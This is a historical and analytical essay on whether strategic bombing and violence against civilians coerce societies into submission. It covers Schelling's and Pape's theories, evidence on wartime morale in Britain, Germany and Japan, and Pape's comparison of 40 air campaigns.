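# Can Bombing and Mass Violence Make a Society Submit?

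## What does it take for force to make a society submit?

Military coercion is the use of threats or limited force to make an opponent choose to comply while still able to resist. The practice is ancient, but in the twentieth century the aeroplane gave governments a new way to try it. An air force could fly over the enemy's army and strike the cities, industry, infrastructure or leaders behind it. This is called strategic bombing, and from the 1920s onwards some officers expected it to win wars more or less on its own. Armies fighting rebels have used a related method on the ground, burning villages or killing some of the inhabitants so that the rest will obey. Both practices rest on the idea that people will give in if someone hurts them badly enough. Mass surveillance, robotic weapons and software that proposes targets have renewed interest in whether this works, since each might remove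 an obstacle that defeated earlier attempts.

### Coercion and brute force

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between using force to take something and using it to hurt someone. An army can seize a port, expel a population or destroy a regiment if it is stronger than whoever stands in the way. Schelling called this brute force. Hurting someone gains nothing directly and is useful only if it changes what the victim, or somebody watching, decides to do next. A bulldozer can push through traffic whatever the other drivers want, but a car edging into a junction depends on the other driver seeing it and wanting to avoid damage to his own car.

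The same act can be brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. In Schelling's example from the American West, hunting down the Comanches to exterminate them was brute force, and raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion, though the suffering might have looked much the same. Purely destructive attacks are fairly rare at the level of national strategy. In *The Essence of Coercive Air Power*, the political scientist Karl Mueller (2007) gives the example of Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. Israel wanted to destroy the reactor and presumably did not expect Iraq to change its mind about nuclear weapons. Most wars are coercive to some degree, because most states would rather make the enemy capitulate than go to the effort of destroying it completely.

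Brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration. Schelling illustrates this with a horse that a man can drag to water but cannot make drink. A conqueror can clear a town by force alone, but if he wants the townspeople to run the power station, bring in the harvest and pay taxes, he has to give them a reason to do so.

Coercion has the opposite weakness, because the victim decides whether to give in. The historian Tami Davis Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, stresses that this leaves the outcome up to the weaker side, an idea that military officers often dislike. Bombing a country into concessions is a form of compellence, which uses threats to make an opponent act or reverse course. Compellence is harder than deterrence, which uses threats to stop an opponent from starting something. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five studies and put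 the success rate of compellence at about 35 percent.

### Punishment, denial and decapitation

Punishment is coercion that makes resistance more damaging to the target by hurting its civilians or economy. Mueller gives the 1986 American air raid on Libya as an example of a small punitive operation. Such a raid does not significantly affect what the target can do. The attacker hopes the target will see the damage, imagine more of it, and change its behavior.

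Denial works by convincing an opponent that its military strategy will fail, rather than by frightening it. *Hammer and Anvil*, the political scientist Robert Pape's 2022 restatement of his work on air power, gives the example of North Vietnam in 1972. The North had moved from guerrilla warfare to a large conventional invasion of the South, which needed supply lines and massed troops. American aircraft and the South Vietnamese army stopped the invasion, and North Vietnam came to the negotiating table.

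Decapitation means killing or isolating leaders in the hope that the state gives in or collapses. In October 2001 the United States aimed its first month of bombing in Afghanistan at the command sites of the Taliban's senior leaders. Pape recounts that the strikes missed Mullah Omar and the other top leaders, and that Washington then changed its approach.

The borders between these strategies are blurry in practice. Bombing a power station darkens homes and also cuts off radars and factories. Two historians at the US Air Command and Staff College, Venable and Lukasik (2021), in *‘Bombing to Win’ at 25*, complain that the line between decapitation and denial is especially thin, since generals are part of the army they command. They have a point, and it suggests sorting campaigns by the expected reaction and not by the thing the bombs hit. Mueller draws the same lesson from Pape's work: a planner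 should know why an attack will change the enemy's behaviour before choosing what to attack. (Pape has a further category, risk, in which the attacker raises the damage step by step and keeps the worst in reserve. Biddle notes that most scholars treat it as a form of punishment.)

### Three aims

A government that orders air strikes may want to change another government's policy, remove that government, or rule the population. Discussions of whether bombing "works" often fail to distinguish these aims, although a campaign can achieve one without achieving the others.

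When force changes a government's policy, the rulers stay in place. Mueller counts coercion as successful when the target complies and would not have complied without the pressure. In *Bombing to Win*, a study of strategic air campaigns, Pape (1996) is stricter. He counts coercion as a failure if the attacker gives up first, if the attacks go on without result, or if the attacker gets its terms only after completely defeating the other side, which means a country can win a war and still fail at coercion. Pape also grades success by timing, so that a surrender long before defeat is an outstanding result and a surrender just before it a minor one. Partial compliance is common, and Mueller's advice for such cases seems right. He suggests listing which demands the target met and which it refused, and spending less time on whether to call the result a success.

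An attempt to bring down a government succeeds, at a minimum, if the attack causes the rulers to lose power. Most attackers also care who replaces those rulers. Biddle points out that a strong enough army can physically remove a government, install another and control what follows, but that the victor gains politically only if the new regime becomes established. Until then, the victor has to provide security and feed people. An attacker that relies on aircraft alone may kill a president, but it has no one in the capital to control who takes over.

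Ruling a population is the most demanding of the aims. The ruler needs very large numbers of people to work, pay taxes and keep the peace day after day, though they would resist if they could. Success means lasting obedience, obtained with resources the ruler can spare. Submission, meaning outward compliance under threat, is enough, and no one has to accept the ruler as legitimate. Air power is badly suited to ruling a population. The historian Bret Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, his series of essays on military history, observes that aircraft generally cannot hold ground, administer territory or establish institutions.

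Once soldiers and police are in place, though, an occupier can rely largely on threats. Schelling remarked that violence made the Danes submit in the Second World War, even though Denmark came through almost unharmed by European standards. The threat of violence was mostly enough. He similarly observed that if jail is meant to frighten people into obeying the law, it succeeds when few people end up inside. A body count is therefore a poor guide to whether a population has submitted, because an occupation with few deaths may still rest on terror, while many deaths may be a sign that the threats are not working.

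Schelling counted this last situation, bargaining between victor and vanquished, as coercion, but Pape excludes it. He does so on the grounds that the victor has already borne the losses of the whole war and can hurt the loser at will, so threats nearly always succeed and we learn little from them about cases where the victim can fight back. The exclusion is sensible for studying whether bombing can spare an attacker the losses of an invasion, but it means that his results apply to occupation only with care. A defeated government may have no options left, but the population under it can still hide people, stop work, sabotage railways or take up arms again.

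### From bombs to surrender: the theory of Douhet and Trenchard

Two officers made the classic case for punishment from the air. Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, set it out in *The Command of the Air* in 1921, and Hugh Trenchard led Britain's Royal Air Force through the 1920s. Douhet proposed to attack city populations directly, with gas and incendiaries as well as explosives. Trenchard spoke more of industrial and transport centres, and expected the effect on workers' morale to matter more than the damage to machines. Both relied on roughly the same sequence. Bombing would cause suffering, which would make people afraid, or angry at a government that could not stop the bombs. They would then press their rulers to end the war, and the rulers would yield.

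Bombing may not hurt enough to make a society submit. Schelling judged that the interwar expectation of "shock and terror from the skies" exceeded what aircraft could do when they carried only conventional explosives and incendiaries. Pape argues more generally that conventional weapons do little damage compared with what a modern nation-state can endure, partly because such states are good at limiting damage and coping with what remains. Mueller finds that air power theorists repeatedly made the mistake of picturing enemy societies as delicate machines, when economies and morale both tend to be fairly resilient.

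Even severe suffering will not make a society submit unless people blame their own government for it. They may well blame whoever is dropping the bombs instead, and support for their government may rise, which is known as the rally effect. Pape adds that wartime propaganda portrays the enemy in the worst possible terms and that even a willingness to negotiate can come to look like treason. In Mueller's view, some theorists also relied on a bad analogy. They had seen what bombardment does to an individual in the field and assumed that a whole society would react the same way on a larger scale.

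People who do blame their own government still need a way to make it change course. Biddle, summarising Pape, notes that secret police or a privileged militia such as the SS may outweigh the effect of distant aircraft. This seems plausible, because police can single out the person who organised a protest and put them in far more danger than bombing poses to any one resident. Venable and Lukasik, who criticise Pape on many other points, agree with him that bombing civilians to make them revolt is unlikely to work, especially against totalitarian states.

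Finally, rulers may have their own reasons to hold out. Leaders who care a great deal about what they are fighting for are often willing to let their people suffer, and Mueller points out that conceding can look to them like a death sentence, sometimes literally. Schelling used London in 1940 to show that the same bombs can affect a population and its government differently. Londoners experienced the raids as pure violence. Churchill worried about panic, but he was not going to let the fear of a few casualties dictate his decisions. For his government, the raids were mainly a cause of inefficiency, because they wrecked transport and made people late for work or afraid to go.

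The sequence works only if every link holds, so modest doubts about each link make the whole much less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links (enough suffering, fear or anger that works against the government, effective pressure, and rulers who yield) has a 0.7 probability of holding, independently of the others. The probability that all four hold is then 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. Pape also allows for a shorter route, in which rulers give in because they want to spare their people, without anyone having to protest. This route still requires enough suffering and rulers who yield.

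### Pape's decision rule

Pape reduced the choice facing a government under attack to one line:

R = B·p(B) − C·p(C)

R is the value of continuing to resist. B is the benefit that resistance might secure, usually control of some territory, and p(B) is the probability of securing it. C is the cost that resistance might bring, and p(C) is the probability of suffering it. The government concedes when R falls below zero.

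The numbers below are illustrative and in arbitrary units. They do not describe any real war.

| Situation | B | p(B) | C | p(C) | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.5 | 40 | 0.9 | 50 − 36 = 14 | Resists |
| Heavier punishment | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.9 | 50 − 45 = 5 | Resists |
| Denial | 100 | 0.3 | 40 | 0.9 | 30 − 36 = −6 | Concedes |

In the second row, the attacker raises the harm by a quarter, and the government fights on. It would also fight on if the original punishment were certain, since 50 − 40 still leaves 10. In the third row, the attacker returns to the original level of harm but cuts the government's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3, and the government gives up.

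The algebra alone does not show that denial works better than punishment. From the same starting point, punishment succeeds once C rises above about 56, and denial succeeds once p(B) falls below 0.36. Which threshold an attacker can reach is an empirical question, and Pape concludes from his cases that attacking the enemy's military strategy is more likely to work in conventional war. Part of his reasoning is that an attacker can seldom reduce B, the value of disputed land to the people who hold it, and B is very large when the stake is the homeland. With B at 200 and the other starting values unchanged, C would have to exceed 111 before the government conceded.

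Bombing can also raise B, which is one way to include the rally effect in the rule. Mueller notes that the issues in a war tend to seem more important as lives are lost and leaders stake their reputations on victory. If heavier raids raise C to 60 but the anger they cause raises B to 120, then R is 60 − 54 = 6, and the government resists, even though a C of 60 would have made it give in before B rose.

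Denial still requires some pain. If resisting brought no losses, R could never fall below zero, and a government with little hope of winning might as well keep fighting. Pape argues that war always brings losses, and that those which seemed bearable while victory looked possible become pointless once it does not. Mueller says that surrendering now must look better than surrendering later.

Nuclear weapons change this calculation because they can impose much higher costs. If C is 10,000, even a 0.01 probability that the attacker will carry out the threat gives an expected cost of 100, twice the expected benefit at the starting point. Pape therefore accepts that threats against civilians dominate in nuclear disputes when the target cannot retaliate in kind, and he limits his argument for denial to conventional war.

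A harder question is whose costs and benefits go into the formula. In *The Mechanism for Strategic Coercion* (1995), a thesis he wrote as a US Air Force major, Mark Sullivan notes that Pape treats the state as a single rational actor. He contrasts this with Joseph Engelbrecht's account, in which policy results from disputes among leaders, who surrender when the war begins to endanger something they value more than what they are fighting for. Sullivan suspects that coercion needs both a failing strategy and a threat of that kind. The formula can survive this criticism if it counts costs and benefits as the leaders value them, but then a raid that devastates a city may add very little to C, because the leaders do not suffer the damage themselves.

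### Why submission has to end the harm

Pape's formula has no term for what happens after surrender. It sets the value of giving in at zero, which is reasonable only if giving in stops the harm. Schelling had already insisted that a threat must come with an assurance, perhaps unspoken, that the victim can avoid the pain by complying, because certain death may stun a man but "it gives him no choice."

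In the third row of the table, the government concedes because resisting is worth −6 and surrendering is worth 0. But if its leaders believe that the attacker will inflict the same harm whatever they do, surrendering is worth −36, and resisting is better by 30. The expected harm is the same either way, so the difference is B·p(B), the expected benefit of resisting. Threatening greater harm then gives the leaders no more reason to submit.

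Pape deals with the problem in words, though his equation does not. Surrender can bring an imposed change of government, the destruction of social institutions or genocide, and where those costs match the costs of fighting on, he expects a government to fight on even when its military position is hopeless. Mueller builds the point into a longer formula, in which the target complies when

B(comply) − C(comply) > p·[B(win) − C(win)] + (1 − p)·[B(lose) − C(lose)]

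Here p is the probability that resistance succeeds, and each pair of terms gives the benefits and costs of one outcome: complying, resisting successfully, or resisting in vain. Pape's version leaves out the left-hand side. An attacker can raise it without more bombing, by offering reassurance or a reward that makes compliance more attractive.

Biddle observes that the target has to believe the attacker's promise to stop as firmly as its threat to continue. Such an assurance is harder to give in the middle of a war than in deterrence, where no attack is under way yet. The target also has to know exactly what the attacker wants and by when. The deadline must leave enough time to comply, but not so much that compliance becomes unnecessary. British officers who bombed tribes in Arabia in the 1920s and 1930s to make them submit understood the need for clear demands. Schelling quotes a 1937 article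 in which Charles Portal, later head of the Royal Air Force, wrote that an offending tribe must be told "in the clearest possible terms" how it can avoid being bombed.

How hard it is to assure people that submitting will keep them safe depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants troops out of a border province can demand their withdrawal and stop when they leave, but one who wants the government itself gone has little to offer the leaders who would have to order the surrender, except perhaps their lives and safe exile. To rule a population, an attacker must convince each person that obedience is safer than resistance. A villager who thinks that soldiers will burn the house either way will not believe this. Scholars of civil war therefore distinguish selective violence, which targets people for what they are believed to have done, from indiscriminate violence, which targets them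 for where they live or the group they belong to.

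## Did bombing cities break morale in the Second World War?

The bombing of cities between 1940 and 1945 was the fullest test so far of Douhet and Trenchard's theory. Britain, Germany and Japan each endured months or years of raids, and after the war American interviewers asked thousands of Germans how the raids had affected them.

### What planners expected

Air staffs between the wars expected bombs to kill far more people than they usually did. Corum (1998) reports in *Inflated by Air* that the Royal Air Force assumed 17 dead and 33 wounded for every ton of bombs that fell on a city. During a war scare with France in 1922, its staff estimated that French bombers could cause 20,000 casualties in London in a week. Bombing in the First World War had killed far fewer people per ton. German airships dropped 175 tons on Britain and killed about 500 people, or roughly three per ton. In 1918,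 British bombers dropped 543 tons and killed 797 Germans, or about one and a half per ton.

Corum thinks people believed the forecasts because experienced officers made them. News from Spain then seemed to confirm what the officers had said. In April 1937 German aircraft dropped 40 to 50 tons of bombs on the Basque town of Guernica. The Basque government announced 1,654 dead. Foreign newspapers accepted the figure without question, but Corum doubts it. That year British planners expected 600,000 deaths in the first sixty days of a war with Germany. In 1938 a group of London psychiatrists warned the Ministry of Health that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one.

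### Britain, 1940–41

The German air force attacked London almost every night for two months from 7 September 1940, and kept raiding British cities until May 1941. The Blitz, as the British called it, killed about 43,000 civilians, roughly half of them in London. Planners had expected about fourteen times as many deaths in the first two months.

The authorities prepared clinics for a wave of mental breakdowns, but the clinics saw few patients, and Richard Titmuss found no great rise in nervous illness in the official history, *Problems of Social Policy* (1950). Most Londoners did not go to a shelter. A count in November 1940 suggested that about 4 percent slept in Underground stations, 9 percent in other public shelters and 27 percent in shelters at home, while the rest stayed in their beds or under the stairs. In Plymouth, Hull and other smaller cities, thousands of people walked or drove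 into the countryside at dusk. Officials worried that this "trekking" meant morale was failing, but most trekkers came back to work in the morning, so it looks more like a sensible way to get some sleep.

People were often angry with the authorities. Londoners occupied Underground stations that the government had wanted to keep clear, and in September 1940 a group of East Enders marched into the Savoy Hotel and demanded to use its shelter. The raids put pressure on the government, as Douhet had predicted, but the protesters wanted better protection rather than peace. Churchill's approval in opinion polls stayed above three-quarters throughout. Bombing alone does not explain this, since Britain also feared invasion and had a new prime minister.

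In *Terror Targeting* (1999), the US Air Force officer Ash argues that morale depends more on a shared purpose and confidence in leaders than on food or housing. If he is right, destroying homes was an indirect way to attack morale. He also argues that civilians in democracies and dictatorships held up about equally well.

The British government reached the opposite conclusion. In March 1942 Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, claimed that the raids on Hull and Birmingham showed that losing a home was especially damaging to morale. He proposed making about a third of the German population homeless. But Solly Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal, the scientists who had surveyed the two cities, had found no breakdown of morale in either.

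### How the Americans measured German morale

The US Secretary of War set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey in November 1944 to find out what the air campaign had achieved. Its report on public opinion, *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947), estimated that bombs had killed 305,000 German civilians and wounded 780,000. About 1.2 million tons of bombs fell on Germany, or one civilian death for every four tons. The old British formula would have predicted some 20 million deaths.

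In June and July 1945, interviewers questioned 3,711 civilians in 34 towns in the American, British and French zones. Some of these towns had escaped bombing, and one had been hit by almost 50,000 tons of bombs. One version of the interview was used only with people who had been through raids, and asked about them directly. The other was used in both bombed and unbombed towns, and left bombing until near the end so that people would talk about the war in general first. The researchers also analysed 2,200 letters captured during the war, questionnaires from foreign labourers who had lived through the raids, and reports on the public mood that local informants had written for Nazi officials.

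The interview answers may not have been honest, because Germans were talking to an occupying power weeks after losing the war and many had good reason to play down their loyalty to Hitler. The Strategic Bombing Survey trusted the differences between towns more than the percentages themselves, mainly because answers varied with the wording and order of the questions. Comparing towns also reduces the effect of dishonest answers, provided that people in bombed and unbombed towns shaded their answers to a similar degree.

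The table shows some of the results by weight of bombs dropped. Listening to Allied broadcasts was a crime, and the radio figures count only people who began doing so during the war.

| Towns | Average bombs per town | Believed leaders wanted what was best for them | Listened to Allied radio | Days off work in 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbombed | 0 | 62% | 27% | 17 |
| Lightly bombed | 500 tons | 52% | 38% | 22 |
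| Moderately bombed | 6,000 tons | 44% | 35% | 21 |
| Heavily bombed | 30,000 tons | 48% | 36% | 24 |

Morale was clearly lower in bombed towns than in unbombed ones. The gap probably understates the effect of bombing, because people in unbombed towns also heard the sirens, took in evacuees and expected to be bombed themselves. When the interviewers asked what had been hardest for civilians during the war, 92 percent of people in bombed towns and 88 percent in unbombed towns named bombing.

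There was little sign of a lasting rally effect. About a third of the Germans said they blamed the Allies for the raids, and about half said they did not, often because Germany had done the same. Some turned on each other. In January 1943 the security police in Krefeld, a bombed town in the Rhineland, reported general delight that the "loud-mouthed Berliners" had been hit again. The Strategic Bombing Survey found a temporary rise in morale in only 2 percent of the cases it checked for one, though it conceded that interviews held at the time of the raids might have revealed more.

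### Why heavier bombing did not lower morale further

Morale did not fall in proportion to the tonnage of bombs dropped, as some planners had assumed it would. Confidence in the leaders was ten points lower in lightly bombed towns than in unbombed ones, and another eight points lower in moderately bombed towns, but it was slightly higher in the most heavily bombed towns than in the moderately bombed ones. Willingness to surrender rose from 51 percent in unbombed towns to 59 percent in moderately bombed ones, and a fivefold increase in tonnage did not raise it further.

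Many of the people who had suffered most moved away from the worst-hit cities, which raised the average morale of those left to interview and may explain part of this levelling off. Greater personal loss, unlike greater tonnage, kept lowering morale. On a composite index, 59 percent of people whom the raids had not directly harmed showed high morale, compared with 53 percent of those who had lost only property and 35 percent of those who had been injured or had a casualty in the immediate family.

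The Strategic Bombing Survey also thought the heaviest raids made people apathetic. They spent their energy finding food, water and somewhere to sleep, and lost interest in how their leaders were running the war. Members of an underground group in Hannover said the raids had made their work harder, since people busy looking after their families had no time to prepare a revolution. The researchers admitted that the evidence for apathy is weaker than the evidence on tonnage, but it fits the German informants' reports. Apathy is also a problem for Douhet's theory, which requires people to be desperate enough to act but not too exhausted to do so.

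The survey concluded that, for a given weight of bombs, the Allies would have damaged morale most by spreading lighter raids over as many towns as possible. It also suggested that better use of such research might have made the effect on morale "perhaps even crucial". That seems optimistic, because the survey's own evidence shows that low morale was far from leading to surrender.

### Low morale and continued obedience

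By January 1944, 77 percent of Germans had concluded that the war was lost, but it went on for another sixteen months. The Strategic Bombing Survey distinguished what people felt from what they did, and found that their behaviour changed much less. In 1944, the heaviest bombing was associated with only about one more week off work, and some of that must have been due to wrecked homes and trams rather than low morale. Otherwise, workers mostly carried on at a routine level.

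The police helped to keep Germans at their posts. In 1944 the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, arrested about one in every 1,200 German adults for a political or religious offence. Nationalism, habits of discipline and fear of what defeat would bring also helped. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's summary on Europe (1945, reprinted 1987) judged that the Germans would have voted themselves out of the war well before the end if they had been free to, but that they "lacked either the will or the means" to make their dissatisfaction evident.

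Willingness to surrender was also weakest among the people on whom the regime relied most. In heavily bombed towns, 65 percent of those whom interviewers classed as non-Nazis said they had been willing to surrender, compared with 20 percent of committed Nazis. The raids frightened committed Nazis too, and on many measures their morale fell more than other people's, though it had started much higher. People who became extremely frightened were no readier to surrender than those who stayed calm. The sequence therefore failed at two points, because fear did not make people more willing to surrender, and that willingness was most common among people who had no power to act on it.

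### Did bombing create resistance?

The comparison of German towns cannot show on its own that bombing lowered morale, because the Allies chose industrial cities, where the Nazis may have been less popular to begin with. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance* by studying what people did. They collected records of almost 2,000 people tried for treason in 1943 and 1944 before the People's Court, a special Nazi tribunal. The charges ranged from defeatist remarks and work slowdowns to the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler. They worked out when and where each act of resistance began and matched it to the bombs dropped on 936 towns and cities.

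Their first method relied on the range of the American B-17 bomber, which could reach about 985 kilometres from its bases in eastern England with a full load. Towns just within that range should resemble towns just beyond it, apart from the bombing. Both bombing and resistance dropped just beyond that range. From this the economists estimated that doubling the tonnage of bombs increased new cases of resistance by about 12 percent.

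The second method relied on the wind. Strong winds shortened the distance loaded bombers could fly, so on windy days they tended to hit nearer targets, for reasons unrelated to local politics. Adena and colleagues followed the same towns from month to month and found that doubling the tonnage led to 4.8 percent more new cases. Resistance did not rise before the raids. The result also held when they allowed for the number of arrests, so busier policing is unlikely to explain it.

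The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Most towns had no new case in most months, so the economists added one to every count before taking logarithms, and that choice can strongly affect estimates of this kind. Trials also record only the resistance that the police discovered. But two quite different methods agree on the direction of the effect, and this is the best evidence available that bombing can weaken loyalty to a regime.

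The effect was larger where people could hear the BBC's German service. Adena and colleagues estimated each town's reception from transmitter locations and terrain. Where reception was best, doubling the tonnage led to 8.3 percent more new cases, while the effect was close to zero where reception was worst. The likely explanation is that the BBC told Germans they were losing and the bombing confirmed it. If so, bombing worked partly by making defeat credible, which is closer to denial than to punishment.

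Their study of fighter pilots gives a rare example of morale affecting military performance. It followed 352 of Germany's most successful pilots, who shot down 1.94 aircraft a month on average. After the first raid on his home town, a pilot shot down roughly 0.4 to 0.6 fewer aircraft a month. The drop persisted among pilots stationed more than 750 kilometres from home, so damaged airfields do not explain it. Pilots were also less likely to die or drop out of combat for other reasons after the raid, which suggests that they took fewer risks. The records give only birthplaces, so some of these men may no longer have had family in the town.

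None of this came close to bringing down the government. Two thousand defendants in a country of about 70 million is one person in 35,000, and a 12 percent increase would add 240 people. In VoxEU's *How Allied bombing and propaganda undermined German morale during WWII*, a shorter account of the research, the economists note that unrest never reached the scale of 1918, when revolution helped to take Germany out of the First World War. They put this down partly to harsher repression by a regime that feared a repeat. The city raids made Germans less loyal, but they were intended to end the war, so the economists' claim that they "largely worked as intended" goes too far.

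### Factories, guns and fighters

Bombing can help win a war without breaking morale, and the case for the Allied campaign is much stronger on those grounds. But the Strategic Bombing Survey found that the early raids on cities had no substantial effect on German war production before the autumn of 1944. Factories mostly stood on the edges of towns, many worked only a single shift, and spare machines and foreign labourers could make up for losses. Output in a bombed city usually recovered within a few weeks.

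Hamburg is the clearest example. British raids in July and August 1943 killed about 40,000 people there, by modern estimates, and destroyed about a third of the houses. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that a series of such attacks might end the war quickly. But the speed of the city's recovery astonished him. Adena and colleagues put the loss at only 1.8 months of the city's industrial production, and cite a British estimate that raids on city areas never cut German output by more than 7 percent.

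The later raids did far more, by denying Germany the means to fight. From the summer of 1944, attacks on oil plants and railways left German forces short of fuel and made it hard to move troops or train pilots. By the winter, bombing had knocked out the steel industry and badly damaged the electricity supply.

The campaign also forced Germany to divert forces to air defence. By 1944, according to Adena and colleagues, anti-aircraft units at home used 12,000 heavy guns and more than 400,000 men and women, and more than half of Germany's front-line fighters were defending the country against bombers. Most German army units had had little air cover since 1943. Even a raid on a city that missed every factory could draw fighters and guns away from the front, so the bombing may have hastened Germany's defeat without making its leaders or people give in. But Britain devoted about a third of its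 war production to strategic bombing and lost some 56,000 bomber crewmen.

### Firebombing and blockade in Japan

In Japan the suffering reached the level interwar planners had imagined. On the night of 9 March 1945, American B-29s dropped about 1,700 tons of bombs, mostly incendiaries, on the crowded wooden districts of Tokyo. They burned some sixteen square miles of the city and killed at least 80,000 people, or nearly 50 for every ton, a rare case in which the British formula was too low. By August the bombers had burned large parts of more than sixty cities.

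Allied aircraft dropped 656,400 tons of bombs in the Pacific war, only about a quarter of it on Japan itself, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946). Japanese civilians lost faith in victory as the raids went on. In the survey's interviews, 10 percent recalled thinking in December 1944 that Japan could not win, compared with 19 percent in March 1945 and 68 percent just before the surrender. More than half of those who thought so gave air attack as the main reason. Millions of people fled to the countryside, but they did not rise against the government, which fought on for five months after the Tokyo raid of March 1945.

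A naval blockade was ruining the economy at the same time. Japan imported most of its oil and much of its food and raw materials, and American submarines had sunk a large part of its merchant fleet before the fire raids began. From late March 1945, B-29s also dropped mines in harbours and straits. Many of the factories that burned that summer were already short of materials, so it is hard to say how much the fires reduced production. By then the average Japanese person was eating fewer than 1,700 calories a day.

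### What made Japan surrender?

In the summer of 1945, Japan's army still planned to inflict such heavy losses on an American landing that the United States would offer better terms than unconditional surrender. Meanwhile, the government hoped that the Soviet Union, still neutral in the Pacific, would mediate.

On 6 August 1945 an American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan late on 8 August and invaded Japanese-held Manchuria within hours. On the morning of 9 August Japan's six-man Supreme War Council met to discuss surrender, and during the meeting they learned that a second atomic bomb had hit Nagasaki. The two bombs killed perhaps 200,000 people by the end of the year. The council split three to three on what conditions to demand. That night Emperor Hirohito sided with the members who would accept the Allied terms if he could keep his throne.

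Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), gives more weight to the Soviet attack than to the bombs. After Hiroshima, the foreign minister was still pressing his ambassador in Moscow for an answer about mediation, which suggests that the government still hoped for it. The Soviet declaration of war ended that hope and raised the prospect of a communist power occupying part of Japan. Hasegawa also stresses that the council did not meet to discuss surrender until after the Soviet attack.

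Pape also gives little weight to civilian harm as a cause of Japan's surrender. In his account, the blockade and the Soviet offensive convinced Japan's leaders that they could no longer defend the home islands, so he counts Japan as a case of successful denial. He points out that firebombing had already destroyed most of the large cities without producing a surrender, which left little for further attacks to threaten.

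Sadao Asada, in *The Shock of the Atomic Bomb and Japan's Decision to Surrender* (1998), and Richard Frank, in *Downfall* (1999), defend the atomic explanation. They point out that on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, the emperor told his foreign minister that the new weapon made it necessary to end the war. The prime minister tried to call the council that day but, in Asada's account, had to wait because a member was unavailable. This greatly weakens Hasegawa's point about timing. The bomb also threatened the army's plan, since the Americans might no longer need to invade. Asada adds that it let the generals save face, because they could say they had lost to science rather than to the enemy's soldiers.

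This last group also has a fair objection to Pape. The emperor decided to surrender less than a day after the Soviet offensive began, before anyone in Tokyo could have known how badly it would go for the Japanese army. But he told the council that night that he had lost faith in the army because its defences along the coast near Tokyo were not ready, which seems much more like denial than punishment. His public statements do not settle the matter, because his broadcast to civilians on 15 August mentioned a "new and most cruel bomb" but not the Soviet Union, while a message to the armed forces two days later mentioned the Soviet Union but not the bomb.

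It may be impossible to say whether the atomic bomb or the Soviet declaration of war mattered more, because they came within three days of each other and only a handful of men made the decision to surrender. The Strategic Bombing Survey argued that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or an invasion. But the historian Barton Bernstein re-examined the Survey's interrogations of Japanese leaders and found them a weak basis for that conclusion.

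The disagreement is largely about what persuaded the leaders to surrender. Neither side claims that the public forced them to, although some leaders feared it might try. The navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, said privately on 12 August that he wanted peace mainly because he was worried about conditions at home. He called the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack gifts from heaven, because they let the government end the war without admitting that worry. His remark gives Douhet's theory some support, since it shows that fear of unrest can influence a government even when no unrest occurs.

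The Japanese government also needed to know what surrender would bring. On 11 August the Americans replied that the emperor would be subject to the Allied commander and that the Japanese people would eventually choose their own form of government. The reply did not promise that the emperor would keep his throne, but it left him in place for the moment, and he judged that enough. On the night of 14 August, some officers attempted a coup to stop his surrender broadcast, but they failed. The rest of the armed forces largely obeyed his order to lay down their arms, and the occupation met almost no violent resistance.

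## When have governments given in to air campaigns?

Several theories of coercion can explain Japan's surrender, because Japan faced bombing, blockade and military defeat at the same time. Other wars did not combine all three, so comparing many campaigns gives a better chance of finding out which of the three makes governments give in.

### Pape's forty cases

In *Bombing to Win*, Pape set out to compare every attempt at coercion by strategic air power. He counted 33, from the German raids on Britain in 1917 to the Gulf War of 1991. He included a campaign only if the attacker demanded something important, the target understood the threat, and neither side had a monopoly of force. When the situation changed sharply during a campaign, he split it into separate cases, because the target then had a new decision to make. Germany, for example, counts once for 1942–44 and again for 1945. These splits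 bring the total to 40 cases.

Pape graded each target on two scales. Civilian vulnerability measured the harm civilians faced from the attacks. He called it high if at least 1 percent of the population might die despite the best precautions, and very high if 5 percent might. Military vulnerability measured how likely leaders thought they were to lose the disputed territory. It was high if extra troops or other measures could no longer guarantee success, and very high if loss was close to certain. He counted an attempt at coercion as a success if the target met the attacker's demands before its final defeat.

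The table shows how often governments gave in. "High" includes very high, and "low" includes medium.

| | High military vulnerability | Low military vulnerability | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High civilian vulnerability | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Low civilian vulnerability | 8 of 9 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| All cases | 14 of 17 (82%) | 2 of 23 (9%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Military vulnerability mattered much more than civilian vulnerability. Four of the successes involved nuclear weapons, to which Pape's argument for denial does not apply. Excluding those four, governments gave in a third of the time whether civilian vulnerability was high or low, but in none of the 21 cases where military vulnerability was low.

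Pape's theory correctly predicted 37 of the 40 outcomes. He points out that someone tossing a coin would do that well less than once in a thousand tries. Beating a coin is an easy test, since predicting failure every time would have been right in 24 cases, but the theory did far better than that too.

### How far the coding can be trusted

Pape graded the cases himself, knowing how each had ended. Leaders seldom leave a clear record of how likely they thought defeat was, so someone who knows that a government surrendered may assume its leaders expected to lose. For Ethiopia, which Italy attacked in the 1930s, Pape found no evidence of the emperor's military assessments and relied partly on what a foreign affairs adviser had believed.

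The theory also relies heavily on its exception for nuclear weapons. In Korea in 1953 and at Suez in 1956, governments gave in although Pape rated their military vulnerability as only medium. He attributes both concessions to nuclear threats. But Britain and France were also under strong American financial pressure to leave Suez, and many historians think that mattered more than the Soviet threat. If neither case belongs in the nuclear category, the theory is right in 35 of 40 cases, and the evidence no longer supports the claim that governments never give in without facing military defeat.

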